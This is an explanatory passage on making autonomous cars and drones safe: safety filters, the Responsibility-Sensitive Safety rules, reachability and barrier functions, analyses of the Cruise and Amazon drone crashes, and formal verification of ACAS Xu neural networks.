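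Owners also face some choices often enough to care about the average outcome. Thoma accepts that someone who faces a risk very often may have reason to be neutral about it, and she limits her argument to choices that are rare and serious for each person. A car might meet 10,000 indistinct roadside objects in its lifetime. Keeping speed each time would give its owner a total loss of about 5,000, compared with 10,000 for slowing down, and would turn out worse than slowing down less than 0.2 percent of the time.

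A designer might also suspect that people who want more caution think a crash deserves a penalty above 500. If so, the remedy is to raise the penalty, and any value above 1,000 makes the ordinary average favour slowing down. Thoma rules out this explanation by choosing examples in which only lives are at stake and each life counts equally. It remains possible in most real decisions, so a designer should check whether the penalty is too low before adding a risk measure to compensate.

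The most serious objection to the fleet calculation is that cars running the same software do not fail independently. Suppose the 0.001 is the chance that a shared fault makes every car misjudge these objects. The average total cost of a million choices is still 500,000, but the actual total is now either zero or 500 million. The average of the worst 1 percent of outcomes is 50 million, compared with 1 million for slowing down. Repeating the choice no longer evens out the losses, so the manufacturer has the same reason for caution as an individual. Majumdar and Pavone's rule applies here: combining costs that rise and fall together does not reduce their risk.

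Not knowing the true probability of a crash has a similar effect, because every car relies on the same estimate. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the true probability is 0.0005 and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.0055. The average is again 0.001. Over a million choices, keeping speed will cost either about 250,000 or about 2,750,000, so the manufacturer has a one-in-ten chance of doing far worse than if every car had slowed down.

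A manufacturer that monitors its fleet can limit this loss. After 100,000 choices, it would have seen about 50 crashes or about 550. If it had seen 550, it could tell every car to slow down, although hundreds of people might already have been hurt. A faulty software update that reaches every car overnight might leave no time to react. There is therefore a good case for using averages for hazards that affect cars separately, and a tail measure such as CVaR for the fleet's total losses from causes that the cars share. This requires knowing which hazards are shared, which the manufacturer may learn only after several cars have failed in the same way.

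## Ruling actions out while the machine is running

A policy that weighs harm against reward will risk a crash if the reward for speed is high enough or the estimated chance of a crash is low enough. Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes only raises the reward needed to justify the risk. A designer can instead forbid some actions outright and have a safety filter enforce the ban at every decision. ACAS X, for example, forbids a climb when a message from another aircraft rules it out. A ban requires a precise boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and a safe action for the vehicle to take when it reaches that boundary.

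### How far behind is far enough

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of driving rules from Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) begins with one car following another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and may be accelerating until it brakes too. The gap between the cars is safe if they still don't touch.

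Suppose the rear car has speed v_r, response time ρ and maximum acceleration a. While responding it travels v_r·ρ + ½aρ², and its speed rises to v_r + aρ. A car that brakes from speed v at a rate b travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so the rear car needs a further (v_r + aρ)²/(2b). The front car, which has speed v_f and brakes at B, stops after v_f²/(2B). The minimum safe distance is therefore

d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

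or zero if this is negative. It is enough to compare where the cars stop, because the formula assumes that b is smaller than B. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car slows faster and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², braking of 4 m/s² behind and braking of 8 m/s² ahead. The rear car covers 10.4 metres while responding, reaches 21.5 m/s and needs another 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. It changes a good deal with the assumptions:

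| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| Rear car does not accelerate while responding | 35 m |
| Response takes 1 second | 63 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 68 m |
| Both cars travel at 30 m/s | 83 m |

When the gap becomes too short, the rear car must make what RSS calls the proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except exceed the assumed acceleration. It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the car in front. Every dangerous period starts from a safe gap, and the proper response gets the car through it without a collision, so the next dangerous period also starts from a safe gap. *Slow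 Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the result for travel along a lane.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the formula assumed 8, a car following 43 metres behind and braking at 4 m/s² will hit it at about 23 km/h. A designer could assume that every car ahead can stop instantly, but this would require longer gaps, reducing a lane's capacity from about 1,500 cars an hour to about 980 if each car is 5 metres long. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

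Even a 43-metre gap can be awkward in traffic. If another car moves into the middle of it, the car behind has only about 19 metres in front of it. Under the single-lane rule, the car behind must then brake for about a second, down to 16 m/s, which may surprise whoever is following it.

### Avoiding blame and avoiding crashes

RSS extends the single-lane rule to other situations through five principles:

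1. Never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Don't insist on a right of way that others have not yielded.
4. Take extra care where the view is blocked.
5. Prevent any crash that can be prevented without causing a different one.

These principles can't prevent every crash. A car surrounded by other vehicles on a busy motorway couldn't escape if they all closed in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. They aim for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They base this aim on the duty of care in negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. If every road user kept to the rules and their underlying assumptions, there would be no crashes.

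A car can therefore follow RSS perfectly and still be in many crashes. In most of the crashes and incidents that Uber's test cars had before Tempe, another vehicle hit them from behind, and under the first principle the driver behind would normally be at fault. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, notes that a clear limit on a manufacturer's responsibility removes a major obstacle to selling automated cars. That gives manufacturers a commercial reason to favour this definition of safety.

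The fifth principle does require a car to avoid some crashes that others cause. Mobileye says a car must swerve into the next lane to avoid a sudden obstacle, even across a lane marking, if this causes no other collision. The principle doesn't require the car in the earlier example to swerve onto the pavement, because a bystander might die. But almost every swerve carries some risk. If swerving has a 1 percent chance of causing another crash and braking has a 90 percent chance of killing a pedestrian, the designer has to compare the two harms, which a ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

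### Reachable sets, barrier functions and shields

RSS derives its boundary from a formula for each traffic situation. More general methods calculate the boundary from a model of how the vehicle moves.

Reachability analysis starts from the states that count as unsafe, such as a collision, and works backwards. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines the backward reachable tube as the states from which some disturbance will take the car into an unsafe state within a given time, whatever the controller does. The remaining states form the safe set. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop, so every state closer than that at that speed is in the tube. If a wet patch could halve its braking, the boundary moves out to 50 metres.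 A filter based on the safe set lets the policy control the car inside the set and takes over at its edge.

Computing the set exactly requires a grid over all the state variables, which becomes too large for a skidding car. Jiang and colleagues learned an approximation from recordings of a real car driven at its limits. They counted loss of stability as unsafe, as well as collisions, since a swerve that misses an obstacle may still end in a spin. They used the set as a cost in a constrained MDP during training, not as a filter. In simulated and real-car tests on slippery surfaces, their car reached its goal more often and kept larger safety margins than the alternatives. The method can't guarantee safety, because the set is approximate and the constraint only limits the average cost.

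A control barrier function, h, measures how far the vehicle is from danger. It is zero at the boundary and positive inside the safe region. The filter allows only commands for which

dh/dt + κh ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes and κ is a positive constant. The vehicle can approach the boundary, but must do so more slowly as it gets nearer. Suppose a drone must stay 5 metres from a building, so that h is its distance from the building minus 5. If κ is 0.5 per second, it may approach at no more than 0.5h. At 25 metres from the building the limit is 10 m/s, and at 15 metres it is 5 m/s. If the policy proposes 8 m/s at 15 metres, the filter changes it to 5, the nearest permitted command. If the policy proposes 4 m/s, the filter leaves it alone.

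The constant κ has to match how hard the drone can brake. A drone that approaches at the limit of 10 m/s must slow at 5 m/s² to keep meeting the condition. If it can manage only 3 m/s², the filter will soon reject every command the drone can carry out, even though the drone could still stop within 17 metres and has a margin of 20. Setting κ to 0.3 would avoid this, but the drone would have to start slowing further out.

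Shielding suits systems with a finite list of states and actions. Before deployment, a computer finds W, the largest set of acceptable states in which at least one action is certain to keep the system in W. While the machine is running, the shield permits action a in state s only if every possible next state s′, meaning every s′ with P(s′ | s, a) > 0, is also in W.

Imagine a delivery drone that must never run out of charge away from its base. Each step uses one unit of charge, or two in a headwind. From three steps away, the drone could need six units to get home, so W contains the states in which the charge is at least twice the distance. If the drone is three steps out with eight units, the shield blocks flying further, since the drone could end up four steps out with six units. The shield permits one step of hovering, after which the drone may have to return at once.

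A strict shield treats a headwind that occurs once in a million flights the same as one that occurs every day. On a road, where almost anything is possible, it would forbid nearly every action. Designers therefore leave some events out of the model or permit actions with a small enough risk, and either way they must again judge how much danger is acceptable.

### A simple controller in reserve

These boundaries make it possible to use a policy that nobody can fully analyse. In the "simplex architecture" that Hasuo describes, an advanced controller, which can be a neural network, does the ordinary driving. A baseline controller is simple enough for engineers to prove properties of it. A decision module monitors the situation and switches to the baseline controller before the safety condition fails, then switches back once the safety margin has recovered.

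With RSS, the decision module checks the safe distance and the baseline controller carries out the proper response. The proof depends only on those two parts, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. But RSS protects the vehicle only in situations that have a rule. If the only rule covers following in a lane, nothing constrains the advanced controller at a roundabout. Hasuo accepts that a complete set of rules would take enormous effort, because each type of situation needs its own proof.

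A trusted rule can also steer the vehicle while an optimised policy adjusts the rule's settings. In *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016) use a simple rule that picks the heading closest to the drone's route that keeps it at least a distance D from another aircraft. A fixed D must be very large to allow for unexpected turns, which causes many needless detours. Their policy varies D during the encounter, within a range where engineers already trust the rule. This improved both safety and efficiency in simulation, though the drone had a perfect sensor and the other aircraft never reacted to it.

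The clearest way to measure how much a filter hinders a learned policy is to run the policy with and without it. Chang and colleagues' comparison of pedestrian filters is less direct because every version had a filter, and the filters acted on a conventional planner. Cars that used their most cautious filter only when needed ended up 3.2 to 3.6 metres from their intended path on average, the smallest deviation in the comparison. A learned policy might lose more progress if it kept proposing actions that the filter blocked, unless it had also trained with the filter.

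### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The simplex architecture relies on the baseline controller having a safe action available whenever it takes over. The controller often takes over in emergencies, when the vehicle's information about its surroundings may be at its worst.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both. The woman had crossed the Cruise car's lane against the signal and stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven Nissan hit her first.

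| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; the car is about 6.5 metres short of the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The car's software commands braking and steering, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
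| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The software detects mismatched wheel speeds and starts to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph |

After a collision like this, the software would make an emergency stop if the impact was frontal, or move the car to the outermost lane and stop there if the impact was from the side. It worked out where the impact had occurred from the woman's tracked position just before it. The car's body hid most of her from the lidar, which detected only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.

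The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map put the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it tried to move over. With either the right impact location or the right map, it would probably have stayed where it was. The software never detected that someone was trapped. It stopped the car because the wheel speeds didn't match, and Koopman cites an estimate that the car could otherwise have gone up to 30 metres.

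Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback worked as designed but relied on wrong information about the scene. Engineers call its goal a "minimal risk condition", which the industry standard defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that this state does not have to be the least risky one, and that the manoeuvre to reach it can be dangerous.

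Suppose, for illustration, that staying put does 20 units of harm, by blocking traffic and risking another crash, and that driving with someone under the car does 10,000. Pulling over at once is then better than staying only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 0.2 percent. If a remote assistant can check the cameras first, and the delay does 1 unit of harm, pulling over at once is better than waiting only if that chance is below 0.01 percent. The software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person, and it had just registered hitting such an object, so the chance was far higher. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but the car had begun moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have influenced this design.

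It's less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her in the first place. Exponent calculates that the car would have had to start braking by the instant she landed in the lane to avoid contact. It adds that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. At that moment the Cruise car was about 23 metres from the point of impact, and it could have stopped in about 7 metres at the average deceleration it later achieved. Cruise commissioned the analysis and redacted much of it, and Koopman advises readers to assume it presents the company in the best light.

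Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The company said that with the update the car would have remained stationary, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

### The Amazon drones in Oregon

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within four minutes of each other at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon, without hurting anyone. One had delivered a package and climbed to 217 feet (66 metres) when all six propellers lost power (DroneXL, 2025). The other fell from 183 feet.

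Investigators gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to the copy of the official record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The update had made the drones' lidar more sensitive, and in rain the lidar gave false ground readings. The NTSB said the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down" (DroneDJ, 2025). The software then shut down the motors, as it would after a landing.

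Stopping the propellers protects people near a drone that has landed, but at 66 metres it guarantees a crash. A simple check against recent readings could have shown that the drone hadn't landed, since it had been 66 metres up a moment earlier. The Uber software in Tempe also lacked a history that would have revealed the danger.

Amazon's earlier MK27 drone had backup landing sensors called squat switches, metal prongs that were pushed in when the drone touched the ground. The company left them off the MK30. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) cites a person who linked this to a change in how the drones deliver. The MK27 could land in a customer's garden, while the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet up.

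As an illustration, if the lidar falsely indicated a landing on one flight in 10,000 and the switches on one in 1,000, and the errors were independent, both would be wrong on only one flight in 10 million. But if the drone needed both signals to stop its propellers, one broken switch could leave them turning after a real landing. Amazon disputes that the switches would have prevented the crashes, and Futurism's *Droning On* quotes the company as calling such claims "irresponsible". Nobody has published a test that would settle the dispute, but a mechanical switch is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a lidar in rain. The two drones failed for the same reason because they ran the same software in the same weather, so neither could protect against the other's fault.

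Amazon later paused deliveries because it discovered in Arizona that dust could also interfere with the altitude sensors, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

### When every action is forbidden

Sometimes every action available to a vehicle or drone breaks a rule, for example when a pedestrian has stepped out too close or a gust has pushed a drone past its boundary. The ban then rules out every action, so the filter needs another way to choose.

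Sunberg and colleagues' drone takes the heading that keeps it furthest from the other aircraft when no heading achieves the distance D. Many barrier filters use a slack variable, ν, for the amount by which a command may break the condition. The filter minimises

½(u − u_policy)² + ρν²

where u is the final command, u_policy is the one the policy proposed, and ρ is now the penalty weight on breaking the condition. This puts a price back on danger. A low ρ keeps the vehicle close to what the policy wanted, and a high one makes the filter depart further from it to protect the margin.

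The form of the penalty can also determine who bears the risk. Suppose a car can no longer stop and must pass between a pedestrian and a cyclist. The filter requires 1.5 metres of space on each side, but only 2 metres are available in total. If the filter minimises the sum of the squared shortfalls, weighted equally, the car passes 1 metre from each person. If the pedestrian's shortfall has four times the weight, the car passes 1.3 metres from the pedestrian and 0.7 metres from the cyclist. An engineer may have squared the shortfalls only because that makes the problem easy to solve, but the choice also affects how the risk is divided.

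A vehicle can briefly breach the barrier condition without colliding. Chang and colleagues prove that a vehicle which starts safe will also be safe at the end of a run of steps if the steps that exceed the condition build up enough margin to cover those that fall short. Suppose a vehicle that exactly meets the condition keeps 95 percent of its margin at each step. If at least 15 of 20 steps exceed the condition by some amount, the other five can each fall short by up to 1.8 times that amount. The guarantee doesn't apply once the vehicle is in an unsafe state from which no command can bring it back.

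### When the vehicle stops moving

A filter that allows for everything other people could do may leave a car unable to move. Suppose a pedestrian stands 2 metres from the car's path and could reach it in one second by stepping out at 2 m/s. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², a car at speed v needs 0.5v + v²/8 metres to stop, and in one second it travels v metres. If the stopping distance is longer, there is a stretch of road from which the car can neither stop in time nor get past first. The distances are equal at 4 m/s, so the filter limits the car to about 14 km/h. If the pedestrian stands only 1 metre from the path, they could be in it by the time the car begins to brake, so the filter rules out every speed above zero.

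City drivers routinely pass people on the pavement, assuming they will stay there. RSS allows such reasonable assumptions because without them a car would block traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes only if nobody else would have to adjust their speed, and so may never change lanes in heavy traffic. But people sometimes act unreasonably, as the woman in San Francisco did when she crossed against the signal, and a filter that relies on reasonable behaviour cannot guarantee safety when they do.

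Excessive caution is also dangerous. NHTSA investigated unexpected braking by Cruise's cars, and closed the case after the company updated the software across its US fleet and showed that hard braking had become less frequent. Stopped Cruise cars had also obstructed emergency crews. A drone can stop only temporarily, because hovering drains the battery. Its filter has to allow a landing before the charge runs out, even if no landing site meets every rule.

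## Proving that a learned controller is safe

Where a safety filter has no rule to apply, the vehicle depends on its neural network. Engineers can test the network in millions of simulated encounters, but they may miss a fault that occurs only in situations they didn't try. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Much of the research on verifying neural networks uses the same example, a set of prototype networks that approximate the cost tables of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for larger drones.

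### Fitting a table into a network

ACAS Xu chooses among five actions: carrying on, or turning left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Julian, Lopez and colleagues report in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the full cost table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers cut it to 120 million states, or just over 2 GB, by removing states in regions where the costs change smoothly. That is still a lot for certified aircraft computers, which have little memory, so the researchers trained a neural network with about 600,000 adjustable values to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space.

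The usual way to train such a network is to minimise the average squared error, but this ignores whether the errors change which action has the lowest cost. Suppose the true costs are 0.50 for a left turn and 0.52 for a right turn. Estimates of 0.47 and 0.55 preserve that order, while estimates of 0.53 and 0.49 reverse it. Every error is 0.03, so the training treats both pairs as equally good. A network trained this way kept only 72 to 74 percent of the table's turn advisories.

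The remedy is a training loss that punishes errors which could change the chosen action. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the formula for VerticalCAS, an open model they built along the lines of the airliner version, ACAS Xa. It has nine advisories, and the one with the highest score is best. If e is the size of an error, the loss is:

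| Error | Loss | Loss when e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best advisory scored too high, or another scored too low | e² | 0.01 |
| Another advisory scored too high | 40 × (e² + e) | 4.4 |
| Best advisory scored too low | 320 × (e² + e) | 35.2 |

The last factor is eight times the one above it because each best advisory has eight alternatives. The ACAS Xu network, trained with a similar loss, kept 90 to 94 percent of the turn advisories.

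The network's best advisory differed from the table's in 2.07 percent of states, and the order of the best two differed in 23.83 percent. A wrong cost for the second-best action can affect the decision because ACAS Xu averages costs over possible positions. Even so, the network did slightly better than the table in 1.5 million simulated encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) was 0.000127 with the network and 0.000155 with the table, and the network also produced fewer alerts and reversals. Julian, Lopez and colleagues suggest that the network smooths over the jumps between table entries, which sometimes makes it alert a little earlier.

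The networks that replace the VerticalCAS table take up 103 KB instead of 1.22 GB, and they chose the table's advisory 94.9 percent of the time. They are about 12,000 times smaller than the table, partly because they cover fewer cases. The table includes 39 vertical speeds for the other aircraft, the intruder, while the networks assume that it flies level. A table for level intruders alone would take up about 31 MB, which is still about 300 times the size of the networks. The match rate also counts a harmless swap between two similar advisories the same as a mistake that leads to a collision.

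### Two units, four cases

These networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive (the unit is on) or 0 otherwise (the unit is off). For any fixed combination of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But the number of combinations doubles with every unit, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

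Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has one input, x, and two units, and its output is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The verifier searches each case for a counterexample:

| First unit | Second unit | Possible x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | x, at most 1 |
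| Off | On | −1 to 0 | −x, at most 1 |
| On | On | 0 only | 0 |
| Off | Off | 0 only | 0 |

The output is at most 1.5 in each case, so the property holds for every x in the range. If the engineer had set the maximum at 0.5, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.7.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex tries to avoid splitting the problem into cases. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, and starts from a guess that may break some of the rules. It then repairs the violations one at a time. Suppose it has to find an x between 0 and 1 for which the two-unit network's output is between 0.5 and 1:

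1. Set every value to 0. The output is too low, so raise it to 0.5.
2. The output is the sum of the two units, so raise the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. The first unit's input is still 0, which doesn't match its output, so raise the input to 0.5.
4. That input equals x, so set x to 0.5. The second unit's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0, as it should.

Every rule now holds, so the algorithm has found the solution x = 0.5 without splitting. In the experiments, Reluplex split on a unit only after repairing it five times. It also narrowed the range of values each unit could take, and once it had split on about a tenth of the units, the narrower ranges often made it unnecessary to split on the rest. Katz, Barrett and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so the search can still be very slow in the worst case.

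They tested ten properties on 45 ACAS Xu networks, which had replaced a single large network to speed up each calculation. Each network covers one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The advisory "clear of conflict" means the aircraft can carry on.

| Situation and required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores within a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; 4 ran out of time |
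| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst action | Proved for 1 network; counterexamples for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | The one network tested ran out of time |
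| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample for the one network tested |

Reluplex also proved three further properties, each for a single network. The 41 proofs in the first row took about 110 hours in total.

The researchers decided that the counterexamples in the 35 networks showed acceptable behaviour, because the networks are biased towards repeating the previous advisory. The mistake was in the property the researchers had written. The counterexample in the last row was a real disagreement between the network and the cost table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

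Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers, because exact arithmetic would have been far slower. The researchers monitored the rounding error but could not guarantee that it never affected a result.

### Faster verifiers

Later tools mostly work with bounds. In the two-unit network, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1, so the total can't exceed 2. This bound is too loose to prove that the total never exceeds 1.5, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two units can't both output 1 at the same time. A tool can split the range at x = 0 and bound each half separately, which lowers the bound to 1.

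Linear bound propagation gives a limit of exactly 1 without a split. Over this range, the first unit's output never exceeds (1 + x)/2, and the second's never exceeds (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these two bounds, x cancels out, leaving 1. In a larger network the bounds are still somewhat loose, so the tool splits the input range or individual units and recomputes the bounds until they are tight enough.

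α,β-CROWN, which combines these two steps and runs them on graphics processors, won the 2025 verification competition. NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Seven tools completed the contest, which had 25 sets of problems. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points and a wrong answer lost 150, which is sensible because users will trust the tools' results. The ACAS Xu networks, with 13,000 adjustable values each, are now among the smaller problems. The largest network has 138 million adjustable values, although some of the questions about it concern changes to a single pixel.

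### Why one correct answer is not enough

Each Reluplex property concerns a single moment. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead and a network advises a strong left turn, then a strong right turn one second later, and keeps alternating. It never advises "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the property for intruders directly ahead. But the drone weaves along a nearly straight line into the other aircraft.

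In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) looked for properties that could each be checked at a single moment and would together guarantee safety. They call an advisory "safeable" if the aircraft can follow it for one second and still have a later advisory that avoids a collision. If a network always chooses a safeable advisory when one exists, an aircraft that starts with one available stays safe.

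Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 of 42,032 queries on an early version of VerticalCAS, or 9.4 percent. In two-thirds of them, the network advised "clear of conflict". Some were real faults, where a collision was imminent and the network gave no warning. Many others lay on the boundary between climbing and descending, where the requirement forces the network to switch advisories at an exact point, which no approximation of a table can do reliably.

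### Following every possible flight

Julian and Kochenderfer instead combined the network with a model of how the aircraft move, and calculated every situation that could follow. Their method for VerticalCAS works like this:

1. Divide the possible situations into small cells, each with a range of heights, vertical speeds and times until horizontal separation runs out. They used 653,600 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to find every advisory the networks could issue anywhere inside it. This took 52.5 million queries to a bound-based tool called ReluVal, and 5.5 hours of processor time.
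3. Start with all the cells 40 seconds before horizontal separation runs out. For each one, calculate where the aircraft could be a second later under each possible advisory, and mark every cell that overlaps this region.
4. Repeat from the marked cells, adding new intruders that might appear from far above or below. Stop when a marked cell contains an NMAC, or when the set of marked cells no longer changes.

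Suppose the intruder is 300 to 310 feet above, and the aircraft is descending at up to 5 feet per second when the system advises a descent. If the aircraft accelerates downwards at exactly 12.2 ft/s², the intruder will be 306 to 321 feet above it a second later. If the acceleration can be anything from 7.2 to 17.2 ft/s², the range widens to 304 to 324 feet. The method marks every cell that touches this range, including parts the aircraft can't reach, so the marked region is always at least as large as the region the aircraft can reach. If the marked region never includes an NMAC, the aircraft can't have one, as long as the model of its motion is right.

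The proof succeeded when accelerations were fixed. The aircraft were always at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lost horizontal separation, and the set of marked cells stopped changing 29 seconds later. This stability matters because the intruder might then keep flying directly above or below at the same speed.

### How much the pilot may deviate

Julian and Kochenderfer then allowed the aircraft's acceleration to vary by a growing amount either side of its expected value:

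| Permitted deviation (ft/s²) | Smallest proved vertical gap | NMAC ruled out? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | Yes |
| 2 | 215 ft | Yes |
| 4 | 113 ft | Yes |
| 5 | 101 ft | Yes |
| 6 | 12 ft | No |

The failure at 6 doesn't show that an NMAC can happen, because the method overestimates what the aircraft can reach. At 5, the proof covers every acceleration that the original MDP assumed for a pilot following an advisory. It doesn't cover the full range that the MDP assumed for a pilot without an advisory, or an intruder that climbs or descends. The MDP can include such movements because it assigns them probabilities, but the proof must hold for every sequence of movements it allows, however unlikely.

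The proof also failed when the pilot took three seconds to respond. The pilot might still be climbing on an old advisory when the system advised a descent. The aircraft could then pass through the intruder's altitude and the system would advise a climb. The network could keep reversing its advice until a near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurred. Adding a rule against a second reversal restored the proof. The designers of ACAS X had found the same fix through simulation.

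HorizontalCAS, a companion model that advises turns, was harder to verify. The proof assumed fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder, which flew straight. It needed 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time, and guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet. The guarantee failed when turn rates varied slightly. After the researchers lowered the penalty for alerting and retrained the networks, they could allow a variation of 0.2 degrees per second, but the new networks alerted more often.

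The method failed under two other changes. It couldn't verify safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. More generally, it can't guarantee safety against an intruder that is at least as fast and manoeuvrable as the aircraft, because the intruder could chase it into an NMAC. The method also failed when the measured position could be wrong by 5 percent of the distance. In many cells, the networks might then advise either a strong left or a strong right turn regardless of their previous advice, so the method couldn't rule out endless reversals.

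### Working backwards from a collision

VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS are simplified models. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues tested the prototype ACAS Xu networks in ten encounters, including a head-on approach and two tail chases. They showed that the drone stayed safe in every encounter when it started within a small range of positions.

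Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to cover every starting position and speed. Their assumptions favored the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeys each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. Rounding makes the number of possible inputs finite, so a computer can check networks of any size or design simply by running them.

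Bak and Tran's method begins with the possible near mid-air collisions (NMACs), divided into 1.27 million groups, and works back one second at a time to find out whether any flight could have led there. It usually found one in less than a minute. They then replayed these flights without the rounding, and the original networks failed too. In one case, a faster aircraft was coming up from behind and the drone was already moving out of its path, but the system turned the drone back into that path, causing an NMAC.

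Bak and Tran proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version with rounded inputs. These speeds are close to the speed of sound, and few drones fly that fast. They found another failure in the original networks at 964 feet per second.

Some of these cases would have been hard to find by random testing. When both aircraft started at the same height, an average of 17 in every 1.5 million simulations ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and nearly all of those involved a slow drone and a very fast intruder. When the aircraft started at different heights, the rate was about one in 21 million.

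### A bound on the probability

Both methods give a yes-or-no answer, which treats a one-in-a-billion sequence of movements like a common one. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, calculate an upper limit on the probability of an NMAC instead. For each cell c, the limit is

P(c) = max over possible advisories of Σ pᵢ · (highest P among the cells that outcome i could reach)

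where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, such as the aircraft accelerating upwards. Cells that contain an NMAC have P = 1, and the computer works outwards from them, much as Bellman's method does with costs.

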